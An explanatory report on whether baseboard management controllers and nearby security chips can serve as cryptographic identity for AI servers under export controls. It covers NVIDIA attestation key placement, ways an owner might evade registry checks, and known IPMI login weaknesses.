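# Baseboard management controllers as holders of AI server identity, and their record of compromise

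## What a baseboard management controller is and how it could identify a server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer inside a server that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, storage and network connection, and it keeps working while the rest of the server is off. BMCs are common in data-centre servers, including those that train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic.

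Governments now care where those servers are. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and an authority enforcing such a rule needs to recognise a machine it has registered before, perhaps years later and from another continent. One idea is to give each server a unique secret cryptographic key, stored in the BMC or in a chip beside it. The BMC is a natural candidate because it is always on, has a network port and does not depend on the customer's software. But BMCs have a long record of break-ins. The authority also cares about the GPUs rather than the BMC itself, so a key in the BMC is useful only if it is hard to separate from the GPUs.

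### A second computer in the box

The data sheet for Advantech's *SOM-RM10* (2025), a BMC on a plug-in module, lists an AST2600 processor from ASPEED, 2 GB of working memory, 128 MB of flash (storage that keeps its contents without power) for firmware, and a 2 KB memory chip for inventory data. The AST2600 has two ARM Cortex-A7 cores and is modest next to the processors it manages. Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, uses the same chip in its recent BMCs and used ASPEED's AST2500 and AST2400 in older ones.

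*Lights Out*, a 2026 slide deck by the security researcher HD Moore, describes the BMC as "an always-on server attached to your server". Moore's firm, runZero, sells tools for finding such devices on networks, but the description is fair. The BMC typically runs its own copy of Linux and keeps its own list of accounts. Reinstalling the operating system on the host, meaning the main server, leaves all of this unchanged because the BMC's firmware and settings are stored in flash memory that the host never writes to in normal use.

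The BMC runs on standby power, which is available as soon as the server is plugged in. It therefore boots before the host and stays on after the host shuts down, stopping only when mains power is cut. It also keeps running if the main processor crashes, which is much of the reason for having one.

Some boards give the BMC its own network port. Others let it share the host's network card, so one cable carries both the server's traffic and the commands that control the server. A firewall rule written for the server may then be the only filter on traffic to the BMC. The choice matters less for identification, because either way the data centre's operator controls the cable and can decide what reaches the BMC.

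The BMC is connected to almost everything inside the chassis. It can act as a USB keyboard or disc drive, and it often has access to the flash chip that holds the host's start-up firmware. Slower control buses connect it to the fans, power supplies and voltage regulators. *PMFault* (2023), a study of attacks through server power management, examined boards where the BMC shares a bus with the regulator that powers the main processor. It argued more broadly that components that are each secure under their own assumptions can become insecure when combined. The same concern applies to identity, because a well-protected key chip may sign whatever an unprotected BMC passes to it.

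The BMC requests a description from each network card, power supply and GPU over the bus that connects them. On the boards Moore examined, any connected part can respond without a credential, so a parts list compiled from these descriptions is unverified.

### What one login can do

Administrators give the BMC commands through a web page or through one of two protocols, the older IPMI and the newer, web-based Redfish. With one administrator login, a person can see the host's screen, type on its keyboard, switch the host on and off, start it from a disc image of their choosing and replace its firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by the company's offensive security team, adds the host's BIOS settings to the list. It also notes that the DGX H100, one of NVIDIA's complete AI servers, relies on a BMC to operate.

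Starting from full control of a BMC, the NVIDIA team got a command prompt on the host's operating system without a host password. Secure Boot, which makes a computer start only signed software, was already off on that machine, but the team showed that the BMC could switch it off by writing to the host's firmware storage. The US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned in joint guidance (NSA, 2023) that attackers can use a BMC to disable both Secure Boot and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs records of what a computer booted.

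Conversely, on several makes that Moore examined, software with full rights on the host can administer the BMC without a BMC password. So although the two computers are separate, whoever controls one has a good chance of controlling the other.

### Four things that go by the name of identity

People call at least four different things a server's identity, and some are far easier to fake than others.

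The weakest way to identify a server is by written data, meaning a serial number on a sticker or in a memory chip, or a UUID, a long number meant to be unique to one machine. None of this data is secret. In Moore's scan of the public internet, 33,440 machines returned their system identifier without requiring a login, and anyone who has read such a number can repeat it. Some of the data is also easy to rewrite. The firmware of two generations of HPE's BMC lists the commands that change the identity data of the host's memory modules as open to ordinary user accounts, though Moore cautions that the permissions firmware lists can differ from those it enforces.

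A criminal case shows how a server's written identity can be separated from its hardware. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused three men of diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for inspection after the real servers had left. Before a visit by the US Department of Commerce, defendant Ting-Wei Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, then put them on the replicas. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Another defendant, Supermicro co-founder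 Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

A replica chip can carry a sticker with a serial number even though it cannot compute anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore suggests that inspectors use serial numbers for screening and confirm with a cryptographic check of a chip that is switched on.

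Such a check needs a private key, a large secret number with a public counterpart. Whoever holds it can compute a signature for a message, and anyone with only the public key can check that signature but cannot produce one. How much the signature proves about a particular machine depends on who else could have the private key.

Sometimes a manufacturer puts the same key in every unit, so every customer has it and a signature shows the product line at best. Moore's comparison of how vendors encrypt the passwords stored on their BMCs includes an example. The keys he describes are for encryption, not identity, but both kinds raise the same question of where to keep them. Supermicro compiled a single key into firmware that anybody can obtain, so anyone who extracts it can decrypt the password store of every unit that uses it.

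Giving each unit its own key, kept as a file in ordinary flash, is an improvement because a stolen key opens only one machine. OpenBMC, an open-source BMC operating system, protects its stored passwords in roughly this way. But the key file is stored beside the data it protects, an arrangement NVIDIA's researchers also found in the firmware they studied. Anyone who gains full control of the BMC, or reads the flash chip directly, can copy the key without affecting the original.

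The strongest grade is a key unique to each unit, held in a chip that signs internally and has no command to export the key. An attacker who takes over the BMC's software may be able to use the key but cannot copy it out of the chip. According to Moore, Lenovo's BMC uses such a chip to protect its passwords.

The Open Compute Project is an industry body in which cloud companies and hardware makers agree on shared designs. Its specification *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) calls this kind of identity key a "trustworthy serial number" and allows only the signing operation to read it after manufacture. A factory can generate keys in bulk and inject them into devices, which is faster, but then each key has existed outside its device and someone at the factory could have kept a copy. The specification recommends that each device generate its own key, and requires the manufacturer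 to disclose which method it used.

However, the wording only requires devices to keep their secrets from leaving "through defined interfaces". This covers attempts to extract secrets with commands, but not by opening the chip.

### One challenge, step by step

Suppose a registry wants to check whether a server it registered last year is still answering. The exchange below follows the Open Compute Project's sequence, with the registry as verifier. The answer is an attestation, a signed report from a device about its identity and firmware.

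1. The registry asks for the device's certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. The manufacturer's root key signs for the device's identity key (directly or through intermediate keys), and the identity key signs for an attestation key that does the everyday signing.
2. The registry checks each signature in the chain, up to the manufacturer's root public key, which it already holds. So far it has learned only that the certificates are genuine. They are public documents, and anybody could have sent them.
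3. The registry generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it.
4. The device collects measurements *m*, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware. It signs them together with the nonce *n*, using the attestation private key *k*, and returns *m* and the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that one follows the other.
5. The registry checks *s* with the public key from the chain, confirms that *n* is the number it just sent, and compares *m* with a list of known good firmware.
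6. The registry reaches a verdict. Inside a server, where the verifier decides about a component, the choices are to admit the part, repair it, isolate it or disable it. A registry would more likely mark the server as recognised, or open an inquiry.

A device that presents another device's certificates passes step 2 but fails step 5, because it lacks the matching private key. A recording of an earlier answer also fails, because it contains an old nonce. Both protections hold as long as the cryptography is secure.

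A pass shows only that somebody with access to *k* signed *n* after the registry sent it. It does not show where the signing happened or what else was in the server. Under the Open Compute Project's model, a device attests to itself and is not responsible for verifying other devices attached to it. A valid answer from a BMC therefore does not attest to the GPUs next to it, which have their own keys in NVIDIA's systems.

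The measurements depend on a root of trust, the component that must work correctly for the other checks to be valid. If it misreports the firmware, no later check will catch the error. It can be a separate security chip or a block inside the chip it protects. The hardware site ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's newer BMC processor, the AST2700, has an internal one called Caliptra.

Components inside a server often carry out this exchange using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for proving identity and reporting measurements between components. The signed challenge is optional in SPDM, so a part whose data sheet says "supports SPDM" may not prove that it holds a key. The Open Compute Project's own SPDM profile requires the challenge.

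Some devices go further and tie the key itself to the firmware. The method is called DICE, for Device Identifier Composition Engine. The device holds a secret *u* that never leaves it, and at each start it computes a key from *u* and a fingerprint of the firmware it is about to run:

key = KDF(*u*, hash(firmware))

A KDF, or key derivation function, always gives the same output for the same inputs and cannot feasibly be run backwards. If someone changes the firmware, the device derives a different key, which no longer matches the old certificate. According to a separate Open Compute Project specification on device identity, restoring the old firmware also restores the old key. DICE measures only what the device loads at start-up, so code that an attacker injects into memory later does not change the key.

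### Copying, moving, relaying and misuse in place

An identity key can come apart from the GPUs in four ways.

An owner can copy a BMC's identity by reading the key file out of its flash and writing it into a second, cheaper board. Both boards then answer every challenge correctly, and if only one is online at a time, the registry receives no sign that there are two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the main security issue for location checks on AI chips, since an extracted key lets other chips pose as the registered one.

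Someone can move an identity key to another server without learning the key. Advantech's module plugs into a 260-pin socket of the kind used for laptop memory. If such a module held a server's identity key, a technician could pull it out and plug it into another machine with a compatible socket. A smuggler would probably prefer to leave the module in place and remove the GPUs, which also separates them from the key.

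Relaying means keeping the part that holds the key somewhere else and forwarding challenges to it. The registry contacts a machine at the declared address, which passes the nonce over the internet to the real board in another country and returns the board's signed answer. Every step of the exchange described above succeeds. Forwarding is not suspicious in itself, because the Open Compute Project's design allows for bridge components that relay challenges to the devices behind them.

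Relaying an answer adds delay, so the usual countermeasure, described in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), is to measure how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns after *t* milliseconds came from at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. An answer that returns after ten milliseconds puts the key within 1,500 kilometres. But this limit applies only to the key, so if the BMC holding it stays behind when the GPUs are moved abroad, the timing won't reveal the move.

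The last way, misuse in place, is to make the genuine part sign or report something false without moving or copying anything. iLOBleed, an implant discovered in HPE's BMCs in 2021, faked firmware upgrades while remaining installed. It didn't need an identity key to do this, but firmware that can fake its own upgrade could also send a false list of GPUs to a signing chip, and the signature on the list would be valid.

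The four grades of identity mostly reflect how hard an identity is to copy. A key in a protected chip is hard to copy, but anyone who can move the board that holds the chip can move the key with it.

### When the suspect owns the server

Most advice on BMC security assumes that the owner wants to know the truth about the machine. The NSA and CISA tell operators to harden passwords, monitor and update the firmware, and put BMCs on a separate network. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) tells buyers to return as defective any device that arrives without an active TPM, or without a platform certificate (a manufacturer's signed list of the components in a particular server) that matches what is inside. In chip tracking, the suspect may be the owner, who has the administrator password, physical access to the server and as much time as needed to tamper with it. According to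 the indictment over the replica servers, the company that had bought the machines was helping to hide them.

That changes which flaws matter. A bug that lets a stranger log in is serious for an ordinary operator but nearly irrelevant here, because the owner can already log in. The dangerous flaws are those that give more control than an administrator should have, such as a BMC that accepts firmware its manufacturer never signed, or a key store whose contents can be extracted. A login bug is dangerous here only if it leads to that deeper kind of control. Patches also help less, because the owner decides when to install them and can keep an old flaw for as long as it is useful, unless the registry rejects attestations from old firmware.

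The Open Compute Project lets an owner add its own certificate chain to a device or replace the manufacturer's chain. This makes sense for a cloud company, which can then check parts from many vendors against one root key and is less exposed if a vendor's key leaks. But a chain that ends at the owner's root key gives a registry only the owner's assurance that the device is genuine. The registry would have to require the manufacturer's chain, or issue certificates itself while it still had good reason to trust the device.

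Physical attacks might also expose the keys that current location checks rely on. These keys belong to Confidential Compute, NVIDIA's GPU security system. Tee and Happel note that NVIDIA did not design this system to withstand advanced attacks by people who hold the hardware. They mention two tools that might extract a key, focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire circuits on a chip, and laser scanning microscopes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) plans mainly for attacks by a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion and, more ambitiously, for open attacks by a state that possesses the chips. A $1 billion budget seems plausible given the $2.5 billion scheme that prosecutors describe. The paper also lists less invasive methods, such as inferring a key from a chip's power use or radio emissions while it signs.

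An owner evading checks in secret must keep looking innocent, a constraint that a hostile state lacks. Destroying chips to learn how to read them leaves gaps in an inventory, and with per-unit keys much of the work must be repeated for each server. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check that can be evaded can still be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. A key in the BMC should be judged by the cheapest way around it, and unplugging a board is much cheaper than reading a chip with a laser.

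## NVIDIA HGX, DGX and GB200: which component holds which key

NVIDIA's AI servers contain many identity keys, but the BMC holds none of the keys that NVIDIA documents for attestation. Small security chips beside the BMC and other components hold some, and recent GPUs each have a key built into the silicon. The BMC collects signed reports from the security chips and passes them on. A valid report that reaches a registry through the BMC is therefore evidence about the part that signed it, which is often not a GPU.

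### Two management controllers in one server

The DGX B200 is a complete NVIDIA server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's firmware guide (2025) describes two trays. The motherboard tray has the main processors and the host BMC, which is the ordinary kind. The GPU tray has the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them, and another management controller, which NVIDIA calls the HMC. The server's firmware inventory lists the HMC as the BMC of the HGX board.

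Other server makers buy the HGX board from NVIDIA and combine it with their own motherboard and BMC. All these servers have the same controller, the HMC, beside the GPUs, but administrators usually have to go through the host BMC to reach it. For example, NVIDIA's log-collection tool connects to the HGX board through a tunnel in the host BMC, using the host BMC's login. Whoever controls the host BMC can cut that connection and can probably interfere with it.

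GB200 systems spread similar parts over a rack, with processors and GPUs in compute trays and NVSwitch chips in separate switch trays. NVIDIA supplies separate firmware bundles for the BMC and HMC of a GB200 compute tray, and the switch tray has its own BMC. According to Lenovo, updating the HMC's firmware on the later GB300 compute tray also updates the firmware of the processors and GPUs. So the HMC is more closely involved with the GPUs than the host BMC is, but this alone does not give it a key that identifies them.

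### Four places for a key

An external root of trust (eRoT) is a separate security chip that protects the firmware of one other component. It controls the flash memory that holds the firmware, checks the firmware before the component runs it, and signs reports about it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study of NVIDIA H100 GPU security, identifies the eRoT as Microchip's CEC1736.

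On the GB200 switch tray, each component with an eRoT has two flash chips. The eRoT reports on the contents of both and on its own firmware, which it keeps in two internal storage areas. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* confirms that each eRoT covers only itself and the component it protects, so the BMC's eRoT reports nothing about any GPU.

An internal root of trust (iRoT) does the same work from inside the chip it protects. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own Arm processor cores, has both kinds. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, the card's iRoT holds measurements of the Arm cores and the network hardware, and its eRoT covers the card's own BMC. The DGX B200 guide lists a BlueField-3 among the server's network cards, so that server has at least three BMCs: the host BMC, the HMC and the one on the card.

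A set of protected registers in the TPM holds hashes of what the main processor loaded. On request, the TPM signs the register values to produce a "quote".

The last component that holds a key is the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe a unique key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each H100 during manufacture. Fuses are switches in the silicon that can be set only once, so nobody can rewrite the key. This key is the most useful one in the server for an authority that wants to track GPUs.

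### What NVIDIA publishes, and for which trays

NVIDIA documents signing most clearly for the GB200 switch tray. Its *Switch System Attestation View* lists each signer, what the signer reports on and the algorithms it uses. The table below adds the BlueField-3 and the H100 for comparison. SHA-384 and SHA-512 are algorithms for computing a digital fingerprint, and ECDSA P-384 is a signing algorithm.

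| System | Signer | What the signature covers | Protocol | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 switch tray | BMC's eRoT | BMC firmware | SPDM 1.1 | SHA-384, ECDSA P-384 |
| GB200 switch tray | FPGA's eRoT | Configuration of the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | SPDM 1.1 | SHA-384, ECDSA P-384 |
| GB200 switch tray | CPU's eRoT | Start-up firmware of the switch's own processor | SPDM 1.1 | SHA-384, ECDSA P-384 |
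| GB200 switch tray | NVSwitch eRoTs | NVSwitch firmware | SPDM 1.1 | SHA-384, ECDSA P-384 |
| GB200 switch tray | TPM | The operating system's bootloaders and the start-up firmware's settings | TPM quote | SHA-384, ECDSA P-384 |
| BlueField-3 | iRoT | Arm cores and network hardware | SPDM 1.1 | SHA-512, ECDSA P-384 in NVIDIA's example |
| BlueField-3 | eRoT | The card's BMC | SPDM 1.1 | As above |
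| H100 GPU | The GPU itself | GPU firmware and configuration | SPDM, through the GPU driver | Not given in NVIDIA's white paper |

The switch tray has no GPUs. NVIDIA appears to publish no equivalent table for the GB200 compute tray, which does have GPUs, or for HGX H100, B200 and B300. The switch-tray table is in NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a manual whose introduction gives its scope as a switch chip and several network products. Fuller specifications exist, but NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists those for managing the Hopper HGX board and for GB200 firmware only by their numbers in NVOnline, the company's partner portal. A registry would probably have to ask NVIDIA for them.

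Firmware inventories fill part of the gap, because an eRoT has its own firmware and so is listed. The DGX B200 inventory lists seven eRoTs, none of which belongs to a GPU. The motherboard tray has one for the host BMC and one for the BIOS (the main processor's start-up firmware). The GPU tray has one for the HMC, one for the FPGA, one for a network card that manages the links between GPUs, and one for each of two NVSwitches.

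Another list in the same guide shows 17 eRoTs, including one for each of the eight GPUs. It is headed DGX B200 but almost certainly describes a DGX H100. It has four NVSwitches instead of two, and its GPU firmware is version 96.00.61.00.01, the version Gu and colleagues had on their H100s. The B200's versions start with 97. The first entries also match those on the DGX H100 page of NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*.

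| System | Components with an eRoT | Other holders of keys |
|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 (inferred from the mislabelled list) | Host BMC, BIOS, HMC, FPGA, PCIe switch, four NVSwitches, eight GPUs | TPM, each GPU |
| DGX B200 | Host BMC, BIOS, HMC, FPGA, link-management network card, two NVSwitches | TPM, each GPU |

These eRoTs probably use the same protocol and algorithms as those on the switch tray. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the eRoT in general among the parts that support SPDM. But an inventory shows only that a chip exists and which firmware version it runs, not what it signs.

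On an H100 board, each GPU has an external chip with a certified key, and a management controller can in principle request a report from that chip. B200 boards don't have these chips, so an identity for an individual GPU has to come from the GPU itself.

Less public information is available on the newest systems. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a list of hardware requirements, specifies a TPM and a host BMC for the GB300 compute tray. NVIDIA also publishes a firmware inventory page for the DGX B300, but like the H100 page, it lists versions and not signers.

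### One request through the BMC

The switch tray is the best-documented example of how a verifier gets a report out of a BMC. The exchange uses Redfish.

1. The verifier connects to the BMC's own network port and logs in. The BMC gives out reports only to users with an account.
2. It requests a list of the parts that can sign reports. On the switch tray the BMC returns five: the eRoTs for the BMC, the CPU's firmware, the FPGA and two NVSwitches.
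3. It opens the entry for one of them, say the BMC's eRoT. The entry identifies the component that the eRoT protects and gives the location of the certificate chain.
4. It downloads the chain. The BMC gets this from the eRoT, which keeps NVIDIA's certificates in a numbered slot, slot 0.
5. It sends a nonce of 256 bits and specifies which measurements it wants and which certificate slot to use.
6. The BMC opens a task and forwards the request to the eRoT over a bus inside the tray. The eRoT signs the measurements together with the nonce. Meanwhile the verifier checks back until the task is complete.
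7. The verifier downloads the signed block and checks it against the certificate chain, the nonce and NVIDIA's list of known good measurements.

NVIDIA calls the BMC an aggregator in this process. The private key stays in the eRoT. A compromised BMC can withhold a report, delay it or send one from elsewhere, but it cannot alter a report without invalidating the signature.

When the request concerns the BMC's own eRoT, the BMC relays the measurement of its own firmware. The eRoT reads that firmware from flash instead of relying on the BMC's report, so replacing the stored firmware changes the measurement. But the measurement covers only what is in flash, so it would probably not reveal malicious code that exists only in the BMC's working memory.

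Step 1 requires a login, and the owner controls the accounts, so a registry needs the owner either to give it an account or to run the request on its behalf. Having the owner run the request is acceptable if the registry supplies the nonce and checks the signature itself, because the proof depends on the signature and not on the connection. NVIDIA's example commands for the BlueField-3 even disable the check that the web server is the expected one.

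NVIDIA states that TPM quotes are not available through the switch tray's BMC. A verifier has to get them from the switch's operating system, through separate network ports that connect to the main processor. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* describes the quotes as covering the core start-up firmware, its drivers and its security settings. A registry that dealt only with the BMC would miss these quotes.

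### If the BMC chooses the nonce

On the switch tray, a verifier can also request the same eRoT reports through NVUE, the management interface of the switch's operating system. The nonce is optional with NVUE, and the BMC generates one if the verifier leaves it out.

A nonce chosen by the BMC doesn't prove to the registry that a report is recent. Suppose an owner collects a report from a tray's eRoT in March, using a nonce the BMC chose, and sells the tray in April. In June the registry asks for a report without supplying a nonce, and the owner sends the one from March. The signature is valid, the certificates are genuine and the measurements match, even though the owner no longer has the tray. The registry can't tell that the report is old, because it has no nonce of its own to compare with the one in the report.

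The owner can do this without breaking into anything. Any administrator can request reports and keep them, and the owner controls the network cable, so another computer can answer in the BMC's place. If the registry picks a random 256-bit nonce, the owner cannot prepare a suitable report in advance and needs access to the eRoT when the request arrives. Another computer could still relay the request to the eRoT and return its answer.

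NVIDIA's instructions about the nonce are inconsistent. For Redfish on the switch tray, the requester generates the nonce. For the BlueField-3, NVIDIA writes that the client must provide a nonce with every request, but one of the two example requests on the same page has none. NVIDIA does not explain what the card signs in that case. HPE also treats the nonce as optional in its version of the same Redfish command.

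An optional nonce is reasonable for an administrator who trusts the BMC and wants a quick look at firmware versions. A registry cannot assume the BMC is trustworthy, so it should always supply its own nonce and reject any report that lacks it.

### Where a Hopper GPU signs its report

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, has a key on its silicon die and also seems to have an eRoT beside it. It matters which of them signs the GPU's attestation report, because a key on the die stays with the GPU, while someone with the right tools could in principle separate an external chip from the GPU.

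In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...*, a user asks whether the eRoT signs the report. Someone whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer replies that it does not. The engineer says that the eRoT authenticates and loads firmware for a processor on the GPU, and that the signing happens in a partition of the on-die GPU System Processor (GSP). But the engineer also calls the eRoT the root of trust for reporting, because it starts first and everything else depends on it. That description could easily lead a reader to conclude that the eRoT signs the report.

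The engineer's last post clears up most of the confusion by distinguishing two signed reports. The GPU signs one on its die. The eRoT, outside the die, signs another about itself and the contents of the flash memory.

NVIDIA's formal documents fit this reading. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an on-die root of trust and a key fused onto the GPU, which together establish the GPU's identity. An NVIDIA article lists the on-die root of trust among Hopper's new features. Neither specifies where the signing happens as plainly as the forum does. But an external chip could sign with the fused key only if that key left the GPU, which would defeat the point of fusing it.

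Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, found independent evidence supporting this when they intercepted certificates and reports on a working server with eight H100s. The GPU supplied the certificates for both the fused key and the key that signs reports. The fused key certifies the signing key, so the certificate chain starts with the key fused into the GPU die.

It is unclear which part of the die does the signing. An NVIDIA talk says one small processor handles attestation, the company's patents name another called SEC2, and the forum answer names the GSP. Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA moved the function from one processor to another as the design evolved. They see no security difference between the processor in the talk and the one in the patents, because both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. For a registry, it is enough that the signature comes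 from the die.

### The GPU's report bypasses the BMC

The documented way to obtain a GPU's own report is through software on the host, without involving the BMC. According to a user's outline in another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the software generates a nonce and passes it to the GPU driver, which requests signed measurements from the GSP. Gu and colleagues describe the same route in more detail. The report they examined has 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values it downloads from NVIDIA.

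The GPU also limits the BMC's access to customer data. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat the BMC as a threat. When a Hopper or Blackwell GPU runs in its confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator, it blocks management paths to that data. The other management paths carry only anonymous information about the card's health.

This weakens one of the main arguments for using the BMC, that it works without the customer's software. The reports a registry can collect through the BMC identify security chips, but the report that identifies the GPU comes through a driver on the host, which the customer runs. A dishonest customer cannot forge the GPU's signature, but can leave the driver off or forward the request to a GPU elsewhere.

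NVIDIA may offer a way around this. An example request in the BlueField documentation is addressed to a target called HGX_IRoT_NIC_0, a name that suggests a management controller on some HGX systems can fetch a report from a network chip's internal root of trust. NVIDIA could plausibly expose GPUs in the same way. A registry could then get a report signed with the GPU's own key without going through the host's software, and the BMC would still only relay it.

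### NVIDIA certifies the keys

NVIDIA controls nearly all of the certificates that link these keys to real devices. Every eRoT's certificate chain ends at an NVIDIA root key, and NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anybody else. This removes a problem described in section 1, where an owner replaces the manufacturer's chain with its own, but it means a registry has to trust NVIDIA's certificates and the factories that issue them.

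The factories' role is clearest for the switch tray's TPM. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) sets out four levels:

- NVIDIA's identity root key certifies an intermediate key for TPMs.
- The company keeps that intermediate key at its headquarters and uses it to certify keys for the manufacturing sites.
- A manufacturing site's key certifies the TPM's Initial Attestation Key.
- The Initial Attestation Key never leaves the TPM and signs its quotes.

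The TPM also has an endorsement key, which its manufacturer certifies. This key can only decrypt, so a particular TPM proves it is present by decrypting a message that no other chip could. A thief who stole a manufacturing site's signing key could certify false attestation keys, but would still lack a matching endorsement key certified by the TPM's manufacturer.

The H100's chain has five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioner (the authority that certifies individual devices), the fused identity key and the attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the rest. Since an attacker could tamper with the driver, the verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own. It also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether the certificates have been revoked.

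For a registry, the certificate for a GPU's fused identity key is better to store than the one for its attestation key. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in the DICE method. A firmware update can therefore change the attestation key, and a registry that stored only its certificate might fail to recognise the GPU afterwards. The same probably applies to eRoTs, whose certificate chains also follow the DICE standard.

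NVIDIA's reference measurements do not distinguish one machine from another. For the switch tray, they omit values that differ between units, such as serial numbers, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. A verifier that follows these instructions can confirm that a genuine NVIDIA part is running approved firmware. To identify the part, the registry has to compare the device's certificate with the one it recorded at registration.

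### Does the BMC hold the server's identity?

The BMCs in these systems do not hold an identity, if holding one means storing its private key. The closest thing to a BMC identity is the key in the BMC's eRoT. The BMC can request signatures made with that key but cannot read the key itself.

The BMC holds identity in the weaker sense of controlling access to it. On the switch tray, it sends requests to the eRoTs and collects their signed responses. It also controls who can log in. An owner who wants to avoid a check can close the account used for it or unplug the management cable. A missing response is suspicious, but servers also go offline for innocent reasons.

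A DGX B200 also has at least 16 separate key holders, not counting the network cards, so the server as a whole has no single identity. These are seven eRoTs, eight GPUs and a TPM. Each eRoT reports on itself and one component, and each GPU reports on itself. Valid answers from all 16 show that the parts are genuine and switched on, but not that they are in the same chassis.

If a registry did have to rely on a single management controller in a DGX B200, the HMC would be a better choice than the host BMC. The HMC's eRoT is on the GPU tray, so anyone who removes the whole tray takes the eRoT's key along with the GPUs. The host BMC's eRoT is on the motherboard tray, so it would stay behind and still attest correctly to the BMC's firmware after the GPUs were gone.

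## Password leaks and shared keys: the surveys of 2013 and 2026

On NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, a registry needs a BMC login to collect signed reports, and anyone else with a login can request the same reports. On many BMCs the login is weak. Under IPMI 2.0, a 2004 protocol still common on servers, the BMC sends a caller a value computed from the password before the caller proves they know it. The protocol also requires the BMC to store passwords in a form it can read back. Neither flaw reveals a signing key held in a separate chip, but researchers measuring these flaws also found thousands of BMCs that use private keys anyone can download, which threatens identity more directly.

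### A login that answers too early

A typical website stores only a hash of each password, the output of a one-way function. At login it hashes the password it receives and compares the two. IPMI 2.0 works differently, because the password never crosses the network. Both sides already know it, and each proves this to the other:

1. The client and the BMC agree on algorithms and exchange session numbers.
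2. The client sends a random number and the name of the account it wants to use.
3. The BMC replies with its own random number and a code computed from that account's password.
4. The client sends a code computed from the same password.
5. The BMC checks the client's code and opens the session.

The code in step 3 is an HMAC, a fingerprint of some data that also depends on a secret key:

code = HMAC(*K*, *d*)

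Here *K* is the password, and *d* contains the session numbers, both random numbers, the BMC's identifier, the account name and the access level requested. The code lets the client check that it has reached the right BMC. But the BMC sends it before the client has proved that it knows the password, and the client knows all of *d*. An attacker can therefore stop after step 3 and use another computer to test guesses at *K* against the code. These guesses cause no failed logins on the BMC, so they don't trigger an account lockout.

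This exchange resembles the attestation challenge in section 1, where a device also uses a secret to answer a fresh random number. Anyone with the device's public key can test guesses at its private key offline too, but that key is a much larger secret than a factory password. Supermicro's current factory passwords are ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion possibilities. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), an account of research by the data-centre security company Lava, estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. The best publicly known general attack on a P-384 key, the kind in NVIDIA's eRoTs, takes about 2¹⁹² steps, a number with 58 digits.

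The BMC needs the password itself to compute the code in step 3, so it must store the password in a form it can recover, not just as a one-way hash. A manufacturer can encrypt the stored passwords, but must then put the decryption key somewhere the BMC can use it. *IPMI* (2013), a one-page summary by the security researcher Dan Farmer, drew attention to this problem, though its statement that the specification requires BMCs to store passwords unencrypted is not strictly correct.

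Manufacturers cannot fully fix the password leak while following the standard. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support article about one of its storage products, calls the leak "an inherent problem with the specification". In a 2021 note on his web page, *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI*, Farmer wrote that the last specification, from 2015, added a stronger hash algorithm but did not solve the problem. He said some vendors had devised workarounds, but he knew of none that had published its method.

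### Logins that need no password

IPMI 2.0 also has a mode that doesn't check passwords. The algorithms chosen in step 1 come in numbered sets called cipher suites, and suite 0 provides no authentication, encryption or protection against altered messages. Fortra's *The Backdoor on the Side of Your Server* notes that a correction to the specification changed the description of suite 0 from "straight-password" to "no-password". A caller who knows the name of an account can log in to it with any password. The BMC doesn't have to prove that it has the password either, so the caller gets no evidence of having reached the right machine.

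Many older BMCs also came with an account whose name and password were both blank. According to Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs*, an intruder could use this account to take over a named administrator account.

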